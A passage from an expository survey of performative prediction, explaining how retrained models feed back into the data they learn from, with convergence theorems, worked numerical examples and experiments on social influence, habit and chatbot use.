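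The successive models can look as if they are converging just before they tip. With a standard deviation of 12.3, the forecast is about 5.6 after 10 rounds and 6.8 after 20. The change from one round to the next shrinks to about 0.12 by the fifteenth round, so an operator might reasonably conclude that retraining has nearly finished. The changes then grow, and the forecast reaches about 11 after 30 rounds and almost 100 after 36. The ratio of successive changes, which estimates b, can give a warning because it rises toward 1 while the changes are still tiny, but sampling error could easily hide the rise.

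### Eight markets for the same songs

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) tested social influence in an experiment now known as Music Lab. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

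When people could see download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs became less popular. The hits also differed between worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

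The researchers ran two versions of the experiment, one with songs in a grid in random order and the other with songs in a single column, the most downloaded at the top. The second version made success more unequal and less predictable. It is close to a simple recommender that continually retrains on downloads and ranks songs by the result.

The eight worlds had the same songs and rules and similar people, yet the same procedure produced different data in each. A distribution map allows only one outcome for each model. An operator runs only one world, and would see its ranking settle normally, with no sign that a few early downloads had determined much of it.

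The lock-in has limits. In a further experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the displayed popularity of songs, so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became partly true, but the very best songs recovered over time because people's own tastes eventually outweighed the false signal.

### Tipping a convention

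Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) looked directly for a tipping point. They put 194 people into ten online groups and repeatedly paired members of each group. Both members of a pair saw a photograph of a face, and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each group soon settled on a shared name. The researchers then added confederates, who made up about 15% to 35% of each group and always used a different name.

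Minorities of about a quarter or more won over most of the group, while smaller ones failed to change the convention. In one case, a single additional person changed the outcome. This is close to what Granovetter's model predicts, although ten groups are too few to locate the tipping point precisely. Centola and colleagues expect the tipping point to vary with the setting, such as how many past interactions people remember. The game paid people to match one another, which makes social influence unusually strong.

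A gradual change in people's preferences can produce the same kind of jump. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants' preferences slowly shifted away from an established norm, but anyone who abandoned it early was penalized for not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm in 96% of cases. Many groups kept the norm long after most members would have been better off with the alternative.

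A deployed model could act like Centola's confederates. A writing assistant that always suggests the same phrase does not adjust to its users until its operator retrains it. If the assistant accounts for enough of what people read, they adopt its phrase, and the retrained model keeps suggesting it. Otherwise they keep their own phrase, and the next model learns to use that instead. Two operators with slightly different market shares could therefore see opposite results, though each would find that its retrained model had settled. Small tests below the tipping point would show almost no response, so operators could not use them to predict the larger response above it.

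## Responses that accumulate over rounds of retraining

In the classical distribution map, the data depend only on the currently deployed model. But people often carry habits, tastes or information from one round into the next, so each retrained model is deployed to a population that earlier models have already changed. A response that looks weak after one round can build up over later rounds until retraining no longer converges.

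### Two populations that look the same at first

Suppose the video site from the first section predicts how many minutes a day its visitors will spend on cooking videos. If average viewing is m minutes and the site deploys the prediction θ, average viewing in the next round is

m′ = a·m + b·θ + c.

The carry-over a is the share of current viewing that persists regardless of what the site predicts. The feedback slope b is the immediate effect of the prediction, and c is a constant. Retraining sets the next θ to the latest average.

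Two hypothetical populations both have b = 0.15. One has no carry-over (a = 0, c = 10), and the other has a carry-over of 0.9 (a = 0.9, c = 1). While the site predicts 0, both watch 10 minutes a day.

| Model | Prediction, no carry-over | Prediction, carry-over of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 11.73 | 13.08 |
| 5 | 11.76 | 14.73 |
| 12 | 11.76 | 28.87 |

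The first three models are identical. After that, the predictions for the population without carry-over settle at 11.76, while those for the population with carry-over grow without limit, with each increase 5% larger than the last.

With carry-over, raising the prediction by one minute and keeping it there adds 0.15 minutes of viewing in the first round and a total of 0.285 by the second. The total approaches the long-run slope, b/(1 − a), which is 1.5 here. For positive b, retraining converges exactly when this slope is below 1.

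If the site compared two predictions for one round, it would measure a slope of 0.15 in both populations, which would suggest that retraining converges in both. In the population with carry-over, the site would have to keep the two predictions in place for 11 rounds before the measured slope passed 1.

Comparing successive models works better, but the operator needs at least four of them. The first three models give a slope of 1.5/10 = 0.15 for both populations. Models 2 to 4 give 0.15 again for the population without carry-over, but 1.575/1.5 = 1.05 for the population with it. The value 1.05 is a + b, the factor by which each round multiplies the distance between two populations with carry-over.

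Carry-over doesn't always make a system less stable. If a population would eventually respond with a slope of 0.5 but covers only a tenth of the remaining distance in each round, then a is 0.9 and b is 0.05. The long-run slope is still 0.5, and retraining converges, though slowly. It would be a mistake to treat the first round's response, a slope of 0.05 in this example, as the whole response.

### A convergence theorem for populations with a past

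Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map. If the data distribution was d and the operator deploys θ, the next distribution is Tr(d; θ). They call the transition map ε-jointly sensitive if

W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε·W(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

for all pairs of distributions and models. The same constant limits the influence of the past and the influence of the model.

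With memory, a stable model is not enough for the system to rest, because the population might still be moving. Brown and colleagues therefore look for a stable pair, a model and a distribution such that the model is the best fit to the distribution and deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged. They prove that there is exactly one stable pair, and that repeated retraining converges to it, if

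ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

The reasoning extends the classical proof. If two populations differ by W, the models fitted to them differ by at most (β/γ)W. In the next round, the populations differ by at most εW + ε(β/γ)W, where the first term comes from their different pasts and the second from their different models. If this sum is less than W, every round brings the populations closer together.

For squared error, where β and γ can be equal, the limit on ε falls from 1 in the memoryless theory to ½. Brown and colleagues show that this limit is necessary, using an example in which the outcome equals 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome. At ε = 0.6, the memoryless version, 1 + 0.6θ, converges to 2.5. With memory, retraining diverges because each change in θ is 1.2 times the previous one.

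Using one constant for both influences makes the condition stricter than it has to be. In the slow but stable population above, ε must be at least 0.9 to cover the carry-over, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If a limits the influence of the past and b the influence of the model, the same argument gives the condition a + bβ/γ < 1, which can also be written as

[b/(1 − a)]·β/γ < 1.

This is the classical condition with the long-run sensitivity in place of ε. The long-run sensitivity has to be finite, so a must be below 1, which means that the past must fade. At a = 0.9, half of any difference between two populations under the same model disappears in about seven rounds. At a = 1, a difference never disappears, and the population may have no settled response to a model at all. Brown and colleagues note that a population with ε of 1 or more might alternate between two distributions even if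 the operator never changed the model. (Some guarantees for other procedures hold for any history, as the next section explains.)

They are cautious about what the theorem means in practice, because an operator has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They suggest taking the result to mean only that ordinary retraining is sensible if people don't react too strongly to the model or to the past.

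### Late responses and delayed retraining

People may respond to a model late because they hear about it late. Brown and colleagues consider a population of k equal groups, in which the first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. After one round, an operator sees only 1/k of the eventual response. Retraining still converges under the same condition as for a memoryless population, εβ/γ < 1, because each group responds to a single model and does not build on its earlier responses.

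They simulated three such groups with the credit-scoring data that Perdomo and colleagues had used. At a moderate response strength, the best-informed group received about 2% more favorable predictions than the worst-informed over the first ten rounds. The gap closed as the system settled, but that would not have helped an applicant who needed a loan in one of those early rounds.

An operator could also wait for the population to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues found that in this simulation, waiting took fewer retrainings at low and moderate strengths of response, whereas retraining every round took less time overall. The choice therefore depends on whether the operator would rather save computation or time.

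Waiting can also be harmful when people react against a model. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is −0.5, so viewers turn away from whatever the site promotes. Retraining every round multiplies the distance to the stable point by 0.4 each time and so converges quickly. If the site retrains only every fourth round, the reaction builds up in between, and each retraining overshoots by slightly more than the last. If the site waits until viewers have fully settled, each error is five times as large as the previous one, with the opposite sign.

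Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, estimate the long-run response without waiting for it. They describe the population by a list of numbers μ, such as average features, and assume that the next μ is a smooth function of the deployed model and the present μ. If B is the table of immediate effects of the model and A is the table of carry-over effects, the long-run effect is

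(I − A)⁻¹B,

where I is the identity matrix. With a single number, this is b/(1 − a). Their theorem also requires the past to fade, in the sense that A shrinks every difference by at least some fixed fraction.

The operator can estimate A and B from recent deployments. In the video example, the switch from model 1 to model 2 reveals b, because viewing had been steady and only the prediction changed. The next switch reveals a + b. Later rounds of ordinary retraining reveal only this sum, because each new prediction equals the latest average, so the two move together. Izzo and colleagues keep the two effects distinguishable by adding small random changes to the deployed models.

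Their algorithm uses these estimates to look for the model with the lowest long-run loss instead of a stable one. In a simulation where the population took 64 deployments to settle, the algorithm came close to the optimum within 50. However, it works only if the general form of the data distribution is known, and the simulated populations followed simple formulas.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets rewards and transitions depend on both the deployed policy and their own previous values. The paper uses a separate constant for each influence and assumes that both constants are below 1. Its theorem for plain retraining again requires a penalty on the policy, and the required weight grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a), where a is the constant for the influence of previous values. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.95 therefore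 multiplies the required weight by ten, and that weight was already extreme in the 2023 theorem for environments without memory.

If the operator waits between retrainings, the required penalty also shrinks in proportion to the policy's influence. Rank and colleagues propose a version that trains on samples from the whole waiting period, with more drawn from recent rounds. This version settled fastest in a simulated grid world where a second agent adjusted gradually to the first. When an environment changes slowly, old samples remain informative, and the larger sample reduces the error in each policy.

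### Phone habits after the reward ends

Researchers can measure carry-over by using an intervention to change people's behavior for a while and then ending it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment of this kind with about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded how long participants used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of them $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150.

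The offer cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group. Over the following three weeks, the difference was 12 minutes a day.

The effect faded, but not at a constant rate. About 34% of it survived into the first period after the payments and 63% of the remainder into the next, so no single value of a describes both steps. Allcott and colleagues instead assume that past use builds up a stock of habit, which raises present use:

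next stock = q × (present stock + present use).

If use rises in proportion to the stock and people don't plan ahead, the three effects imply that q is about 0.29. Most of the stock disappears within three weeks, but the extra phone use it causes partly replenishes it. Under these assumptions, a permanent change in incentives would eventually have about 1.9 times its immediate effect.

The researchers' full model gives a similar multiplier of about 2.2. They estimate that lack of self-control adds 22 minutes a day without habit formation and 48 minutes with it. If the same multiplier applied to people's responses to a retrained feed, an immediate slope of 0.15 would become about 0.33 in the long run. The long-run slope would exceed 1 only if the immediate slope were above roughly 0.46. Habit of this strength is much less likely to prevent convergence than the carry-over of 0.9 in the video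 example.

However, "immediate" here means within three weeks, and many platforms retrain daily. The measured fading corresponds to a daily carry-over of 0.95 to 0.98. A one-day test would miss nearly all the effect of habit, even though the habit is only moderately strong.

The experiment also gives some support to a transition map that depends on the past but not on expectations about the future. Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance and correctly predicted that their use would stay lower afterward. Someone who acted on that knowledge would have cut down early to make the later reduction easier. Participants did so only slightly, if at all, and their response was 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully plan ahead.

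These numbers measure the carry-over rather than the effect of a new model, because the researchers changed people's incentives and left the apps' algorithms alone. The participants had also responded to ads on Facebook and Instagram during the first months of the pandemic, so other people, or the same people in another year, might form stronger or weaker habits.

### A small bias that passes through a machine and back

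*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) follows a bias from people to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

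The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it labeled 65.3% of new groups of faces "more sad". Another 50 people then did the task 300 times. Each time, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

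An experiment that stopped after the first block would have found almost no influence. By the last block, the participants' bias was about three quarters of the network's (11.4 points compared with 15.3). Bias did not increase when the researchers replaced the network's judgments with other people's. It increased when they presented the network as a person, but less than when participants knew it was an AI.

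One trip around this loop raised the bias from 3.1 to 11.4 points, but that doesn't establish that repeated retraining would keep raising it. The researchers did not train a second network on the new answers in this experiment, and most of the growth came from the network. Participants answered correctly only 63% of the time, and when labels are this noisy, a classifier can reduce its errors by favoring the more common label. When trained on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", the network output "more sad" every time. Training it on accurate labels altered to contain the same 3-point bias left its bias at 3 points.

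If people always absorbed three quarters of a network's bias, a loop with accurate labels would shrink a 3-point bias to about 2 points in one round of retraining. The same human response could therefore fade or grow, depending on how the operator fits the model. The extreme case, a network trained on random labels, is another example of a jump. The network would switch from always answering "more sad" to always answering "more happy" as the share of "more sad" labels fell below half.

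The bias grew over a single session, while people were still using the network. This shows that influence can accumulate, but not how much of it would last through the days or weeks between one commercial model and the next. People also corrected themselves when they worked alone. In the original group of 50, the share of "more sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% in the rest.

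### Weeks with the same chatbot

Trials in which people use one chatbot for several weeks show how a response develops under constant exposure. In the simple equation, the effect starts at b and rises toward b/(1 − a). If a is small, the effect reaches its final level almost at once.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, the shift toward asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then stayed about level, which is consistent with a small carry-over. There was also no sign that overconfidence built up gradually, though a small effect could have gone undetected.

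The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found changes in both directions. The gap in engagement between warm and cold chatbots shrank, so a developer who tested for one day would have overestimated the lasting effect of warmth on ratings by a factor of almost three. With a positive carry-over, the simple equation can't produce this decline because it doesn't account for people getting tired of something.

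Users' sadness about losing the chatbot grew, and a month with a warm chatbot had a lasting effect on their intention to seek AI companionship, but a single session did not. Either the effects of repeated sessions accumulated, or the effect of a single session faded before the researchers measured it. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers would need to ask the month-long users again some weeks after their last session.

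Another four-week trial shows why long exposure is hard to study. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way around.

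Responses therefore differ in how much they fade. Phone habits lost about four fifths of their initial strength within six weeks, and persuasion by a chatbot also faded considerably within a month, but attachment grew for as long as researchers followed it. None of these trials retrained its chatbot on the participants' responses, so they provide evidence only about parts of the retraining loop.

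### When models and preferences change together

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which a model learns from those of its own outputs that users pick. Image generators and chatbots can enter this loop when people share their favorite results and developers collect them as training data.

Each round has these steps:

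1. The model generates several candidates, and a user picks one. An item's reward r, between −1 and 1, measures how well its features match the user's present preferences. The chance of picking an item is proportional to e^(s·r), where s is the sharpness of choice.
2. The developer trains the next model on a mixture. A share η consists of the picked items, and the rest is reference data from a fixed source.
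3. Preferences move a fraction g of the way toward the average features of what the new model generates.

The last step is the mere-exposure rule from the section on preferences. It also gives the population its memory, because it keeps a share 1 − g of the old preferences.

Suppose the developer uses no reference data (η = 1), and the model starts out generating equal amounts of jazz and pop. Users rate jazz only 0.1 higher than pop. With s = 1, g = 0.1 and many candidates, each round multiplies the ratio of jazz to pop by e^(difference in reward), or about 1.1 at first. As jazz becomes more common, users come to like it more, and the ratio grows faster. Jazz makes up 79% of the output after 10 rounds and 99.7% after 20.

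If preferences never changed, jazz would still take over, though it would reach only 88% after 20 rounds, so repeated picking is enough to cause the collapse. Preference drift mainly affects which item wins. If users again rate jazz 0.1 higher but the model starts with 90% pop, hearing so much pop reverses their preference within two rounds, and jazz disappears.

Wei and colleagues prove that when the developer trains only on picked output, retraining can end with the model generating any single item and nothing else, and with users' preferences matching that item completely. If no other item has the same features, a model and population that start close enough to such an end point will converge to it. Retraining then settles, but the end point depends on where the model and population start, as with search rankings ordered by clicks.

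### How much reference data is enough

Reference data pull the model back toward a fixed mixture in every round. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and preferences converge to a single end point from any start if

η × [2e^(2s)(2 + e^(2s)) + 4s·e^(4s)] < 1.

This condition does not depend on the rate of drift, g. Preferences that move 1% of the way in each round eventually go as far as preferences that move 50%, so slow drift doesn't relax the requirement. The long-run slope is the same in both cases because a smaller immediate effect comes with a larger carry-over.

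The table shows the largest share of picked output that the theorem allows. The second column describes how sharply people choose between an item with reward 1 and an item with reward 0.

| Sharpness s | Chance of picking the better item | Picked output must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 99% | about 1 part in 10 billion |

At the moderate sharpness of 1, fewer than 3 training items in 1,000 could come from users' picks, so a developer who followed that limit would learn almost nothing from users.

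Convergence probably requires much less reference data than the theorem does. If people picked items at random, the picked items would have the same mixture as the model's output, and any amount of reference data would be enough for convergence. Even then, the theorem requires at least 83% reference data, because it adds up several worst cases.

Simulations by Wei and colleagues suggest the same. They retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on ten categories of pictures, using a formula in place of users and a sharpness of 5. Without reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% when the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, and cats came to dominate when they initially preferred cats. When reference images made up 90% of the training data, all categories stayed close to equal under both initial preferences, although the share of picked output was about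 a billion times the theorem's limit. With half reference data, airplanes leveled off at around 50%.

The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep each of four categories above 8% of the output. An even mixture of reference images achieved this when it made up 80% of the training data, but not when it made up half. A mixture weighted toward the four categories achieved it when it made up 33%.

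These simulations are better evidence about picking than about changing preferences. In the main runs, preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, so they could have covered at most 18% of the distance in 20 rounds. As a result, the two runs with reference data still had very different simulated preferences at the end. Their similar outputs fit the theorem, but the runs were too short to show the preferences converging too.

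The drift rule is an assumption. Wei and colleagues support it with studies in which AI writing tools changed people's opinions or the style of their text, but none of those studies measured g or tested whether preferences move toward the average of what people see. The rule also leaves out boredom and any return to an earlier taste, both of which could weaken lock-in.

The theorem also assumes that the reference data never change. Archives from before a model's release would meet that condition, but they become out of date. If a developer instead keeps collecting new work from people who use the model, the supposedly independent data will change as the users' preferences change, and the guarantee will no longer apply.

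## Convergence results that do not need a weak or smooth response

When ρ is above 1, retraining may miss a stable model that exists, and no other fast procedure is likely to find one for every population. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ slightly exceeds 1, even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly to the model. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that solves the hardest of them quickly in every case. These include finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone.

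Results that cover strong or abrupt responses either assume that the population has some other structure or guarantee something weaker than a single stable model.

### Why a linear response can be hard

With squared error, retraining replaces θ with g(θ), the average outcome under the model θ. For the proof, Anagnostides and colleagues construct populations where the stable points of g encode the solution to a known hard problem. As the tolerance for deviation from exact stability shrinks, the hard cases have ρ closer to 1. At a tolerance of 0.001, finding a stable model is already hard among populations with ρ of at most 1.07.

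Finding a stable model can be hard even when the response is linear. For the runaway target in the first section, solving θ = 1 + 1.2θ gives the stable point of −5, and a computer can quickly solve many such equations together. The problem becomes harder when the parameters have limits, such as a rule that each must lie between 0 and 1. Each parameter in a stable model may then sit at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so twenty parameters allow about 3.5 billion combinations, each with different equations to solve.

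Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that when a procedure learns about the population only by retraining, the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

These worst-case results show that hard populations exist, but not that any real population of viewers or borrowers is one of them. The first section described a population with a ρ of 3 in which retraining settles after one round. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard the problem is under the standard model of strategic response, in which fully informed people make whatever change brings them the greatest net gain, but they suspect it may be easier.

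### A signal that the model cannot move

Hardt obtains convergence under strong feedback by assuming the structure of the watch-time example in the first section. The average outcome for each item is s + b × (prediction), where the stable signal s, such as a video's quality, is the part that no model can move. The operator minimizes squared error plus a penalty, λ times the square of the prediction. The argument has three steps:

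1. If the average outcome for an item is m, the penalized loss of predicting f is (f − m)² + λf², plus a constant. It is lowest at f = m/(1 + λ).
2. Under the deployed prediction fₜ, m equals s + bfₜ. Retraining therefore sets fₜ₊₁ = (s + bfₜ)/(1 + λ).
3. The prediction that this rule leaves unchanged is s/(1 + λ − b). Each round multiplies the distance to it by b/(1 + λ).

Retraining converges from every starting point exactly when the size of b is below 1 + λ. The operator can therefore offset feedback of any strength by choosing a large enough penalty, even if s is much smaller than the model's influence.

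When b = 3, each predicted minute adds three minutes of viewing. With a penalty of λ = 6, retraining from 0 on a video with s = 4 gives predictions of 0.57, 0.82 and 0.92, and converges to 4/(7 − 3) = 1. Each round shrinks the error to 3/7 of its previous size, whereas without the penalty the error would triple each round.

Retraining converges to a badly calibrated model. When the model predicts 1 minute, people watch 4 + 3 = 7 minutes. An operator who removed the penalty would see the mismatch, correct it, and restart the runaway loop.

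Without the penalty, the stable prediction is 4/(1 − 3) = −2. It is self-consistent, since 4 + 3 × (−2) = −2, but watch time cannot be negative. The unpenalized model also ranks videos backward. It predicts −1 for a video with half the quality (s = 2), which puts that video above the better one. The penalized model ranks them correctly, predicting 1 for the better video and 0.5 for the other. Hardt therefore concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives rather than the absolute numbers.

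Hardt's closing example is a click that depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality. This corresponds to b = 0.9 in the equations. Retraining then converges without a penalty, though it takes 22 rounds to reduce an error tenfold. The penalty is needed only when b is 1 or more, or −1 or less.

Even the ranking depends on b being the same for every item. With λ = 6, a video with s = 4 and no feedback (b = 0) gets a prediction of 4/7, or 0.57. A video with s = 2 and b = 5 gets 2/2 = 1 and ranks above it. A penalty above 9 would restore the right order here, but an operator would need to know how much b varies to choose it.

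The method also relies on small predictions having little influence, but many services use only the order of the predictions. Suppose two videos would be watched for 4 and 3 minutes on merit, and the top place adds 3 minutes. If the worse video starts at the top, it gets 6 minutes and the better one gets 4. The penalty divides both predictions by the same number, so the worse video stays on top forever. Hardt also analyzes rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, which recovers the direction of the signal for any positive b. That wouldn't help here either, because it leaves the order unchanged.

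### What a penalty can remove

Hardt treats a penalty as a way to control the model's influence on people. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that increasing regularization to push ρ below 1 can be destructive because it may eliminate "the meaningful equilibria". They give no example, but a self-fulfilling forecast is one.

Suppose a bank survives if its forecast probability of survival is above ½, because depositors then leave their money in, and fails otherwise. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both stable. Now suppose the fit includes a penalty with λ = 2. After a forecast of 1 the bank survives, but the penalty lowers the next forecast to 1/3. Depositors then withdraw their money, the bank fails, and the following forecast is 0. The penalty has removed the equilibrium in which the bank survives.

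An operator who penalized distance from 1 instead of from 0 would remove the other equilibrium. After a failure, the penalized fit would be 2/3, depositors would return, and the forecast would rise to 1. The value the penalty pulls toward therefore determines whether the bank survives.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different populations. Hardt's equations have only one stable prediction whenever b differs from 1, and nobody would want that prediction when b is large and positive. In populations with several stable models, convergence under a heavy penalty shows only that the penalty has selected one of them. A penalty can also outweigh the data, as it did in the reinforcement-learning example with λ = 76,000.

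### When outcomes contain such a signal

Some human outcomes depend partly on things the model can't change. Borrowers' incomes limit what they can repay, whatever a bank predicts. In the Music Lab experiments, the very best songs regained their popularity after the researchers reversed the popularity order shown to listeners. Google's top result also got more clicks in first place than other results did when moved there.

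The case for tastes is weaker. Under the rules of Curmei and colleagues, a listener's taste settles at a mixture of what the service plays and a personal baseline, which has a weight of only 9% at the rates in their simulations. If people didn't return to a baseline, constant exposure would eventually replace their original taste. Conventions may contain no signal either. In Centola's naming game, the groups had no strong reason to prefer one name to another, so there was little for retraining to recover. If s is 0 for every item, a sufficiently penalized model converges to predicting 0 for everything, which is stable but useless for ranking.

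A signal that looks fixed over a month can also move over several years, perhaps because earlier models changed what people like. Hardt allows both s and b to vary over time. As long as b stays below 1 + λ by a fixed margin, the effect of the starting model still fades with retraining, but the retrained models follow the moving signal and need not settle on any single model.

### Randomizing over past models

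Farina and Perdomo need no assumption about how people respond, because they require a mixture of models, rather than a single model, to be stable. The operator keeps every model deployed so far and draws one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

Their theorem uses regret, which is the total loss of the deployed models, each measured on the data collected while it was in use, minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on all those data. A no-regret procedure makes the average regret per round shrink to zero for any data, even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model. Online gradient descent does this for convex losses if its steps shrink at the right rate, and refitting to all the data collected so far does it for strongly convex losses.

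The theorem applies to any no-regret procedure. After T rounds, a mixture that gives equal weight to the T models is stable up to the average regret, on average over the sampled data. The proof fits in three steps:

1. Pick any rival model. The mixture's disadvantage against it is the average, over all rounds, of the deployed model's expected loss minus the rival's, both on that round's distribution D(θₜ).
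2. The operator saw only a sample from each D(θₜ). Since each model was fixed before its sample was drawn, the sampling errors average out to zero in expectation.
3. What remains is the average difference in loss on the observed data. By definition, this is at most the average regret, whichever rival was picked.

No step in the proof compares the data under one model with the data under another, so the proof doesn't use ε, and the distribution map can be discontinuous anywhere.

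### The alternating example again

In the alternating example, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest round has a loss of 1 every time, while a constant prediction of ½ would have a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes. The average regret therefore stays at 0.75, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

If the operator instead refits to all past outcomes, each new prediction is their average:

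| Round | Prediction | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The average regret is 0.30 after six rounds and about 0.025 after 100. From the third round on, half of the predictions are exactly ½ and produce an outcome of 1, while the others are slightly above ½ and produce 0. Outcomes under the mixture are therefore evenly split, and no single prediction does better on them than ½. (The formula printed in the paper puts almost all of these predictions at or below ½, but then the outcome would always be 1 and the mixture would not be stable.)

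The individual predictions approach ½, although ½ is not a stable model. The mixture is stable because it includes models on both sides of the jump.

### What a stable mixture leaves open

The theorem covers a model drawn at random from the whole history, including early models. It doesn't guarantee that the newest model will settle, so it doesn't cover an operator who deploys only that one. Randomizing also has a drawback for the people affected. If a school system drew a model at random for each student, two students with identical records could get different risk labels.

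The average regret can also fall to zero when people never stop changing, as in the alternating example, where the outcomes switch between 1 and 0 forever.

A stable mixture can also be bad, just as a stable model need not be the best one. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work in which stable solutions have the highest possible loss once the model's own influence is counted. This loss measures the operator's prediction errors rather than anyone's welfare.

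The guarantee is weaker still when the data depend on the whole history of models. In that case, Farina and Perdomo prove only that the sequence of models is stable, meaning that no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually occurred. The operator can't reproduce those data by drawing old models at random, because the data depended on the order of deployment. For example, viewing grew without limit in the video audience with a carry-over of 0.9. If viewing were capped at two hours a day, it would rise to the cap, the model would learn to predict two hours, and the sequence would count as stable.

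The theorem also requires a convex loss. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a nonconvex loss for which some single model beats every mixture by at least ¼. Neural network losses are generally not convex in the network's parameters, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

### How many deployments it takes

Gradient descent can take many deployments to produce a nearly stable mixture. For a convex loss, the guaranteed tolerance after T rounds is proportional to 1/√T, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many deployments. With constants of ordinary size, a tolerance of 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day, as Farina and Perdomo point out, yet deploy only a few dozen models a year.

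Farina and Perdomo's newer procedure chooses each model to be as informative as possible. The operator uses the data from each deployment to discard a large part of the remaining search region, and at the end calculates each deployed model's weight in the mixture. For a model with d parameters, the number of deployments grows roughly as d × log(1/tolerance). If d is 10, halving the tolerance adds about seven deployments, ignoring constant factors. The procedure would be impractical for a model with a million parameters. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small enough.

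They also connect mixtures to the classical theory by showing that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in one of these mixtures gives a single model that is stable to the same tolerance. This includes ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail. When ρ is above 1, averaging can fail, as a prediction of ½ does in the alternating example.

Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice" and cite the studies of Wisconsin schools and search results. As earlier sections explained, the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, but their theorem holds whether or not the response is smooth.

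### Data from outside the loop

Models are rarely the only influence on their training data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, split the data in each round into two parts:

(1 − u)·D(θ) + u·P.

D(θ) is the usual response to the model. P comes from sources that the model does not affect, such as applicants who can't change their records, and u is its share. Only the first part responds when the model changes, so the condition for convergence relaxes to

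(1 − u)ρ < 1.

An outside share above one sixth is enough when ρ is 1.2, but it has to be above two thirds when ρ is 3.

In the runaway example, the target has a mean of 1 + 1.2θ. If a quarter of the data instead come from an outside source with a mean of 1, the overall mean becomes 1 + 0.9θ. Retraining then converges to 10, whereas without the outside data it moves away from the fixed point at −5.

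The outside source must also stay fixed. In this example, a rise of 1 in its mean moves the stable prediction by 2.5, because the feedback amplifies the change. If the outside mean rises by 1 every round, the retrained model's prediction eventually stays 25 below the current stable prediction. The operator would see an error of only 2.5 in each round's data and could easily underestimate how far behind the model was.

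Lee and Zrnic found the same trade-off in a simulation based on credit records, in which some applicants adjusted their features to the model and others did not. They measured how much more loss retraining incurred than each round's stable model. A larger outside share reduced this excess loss when the outside group stayed the same, but increased it when the group's average features changed at random every round. The simulation used a formula for the applicants' response, so it doesn't measure how large u is in real lending.

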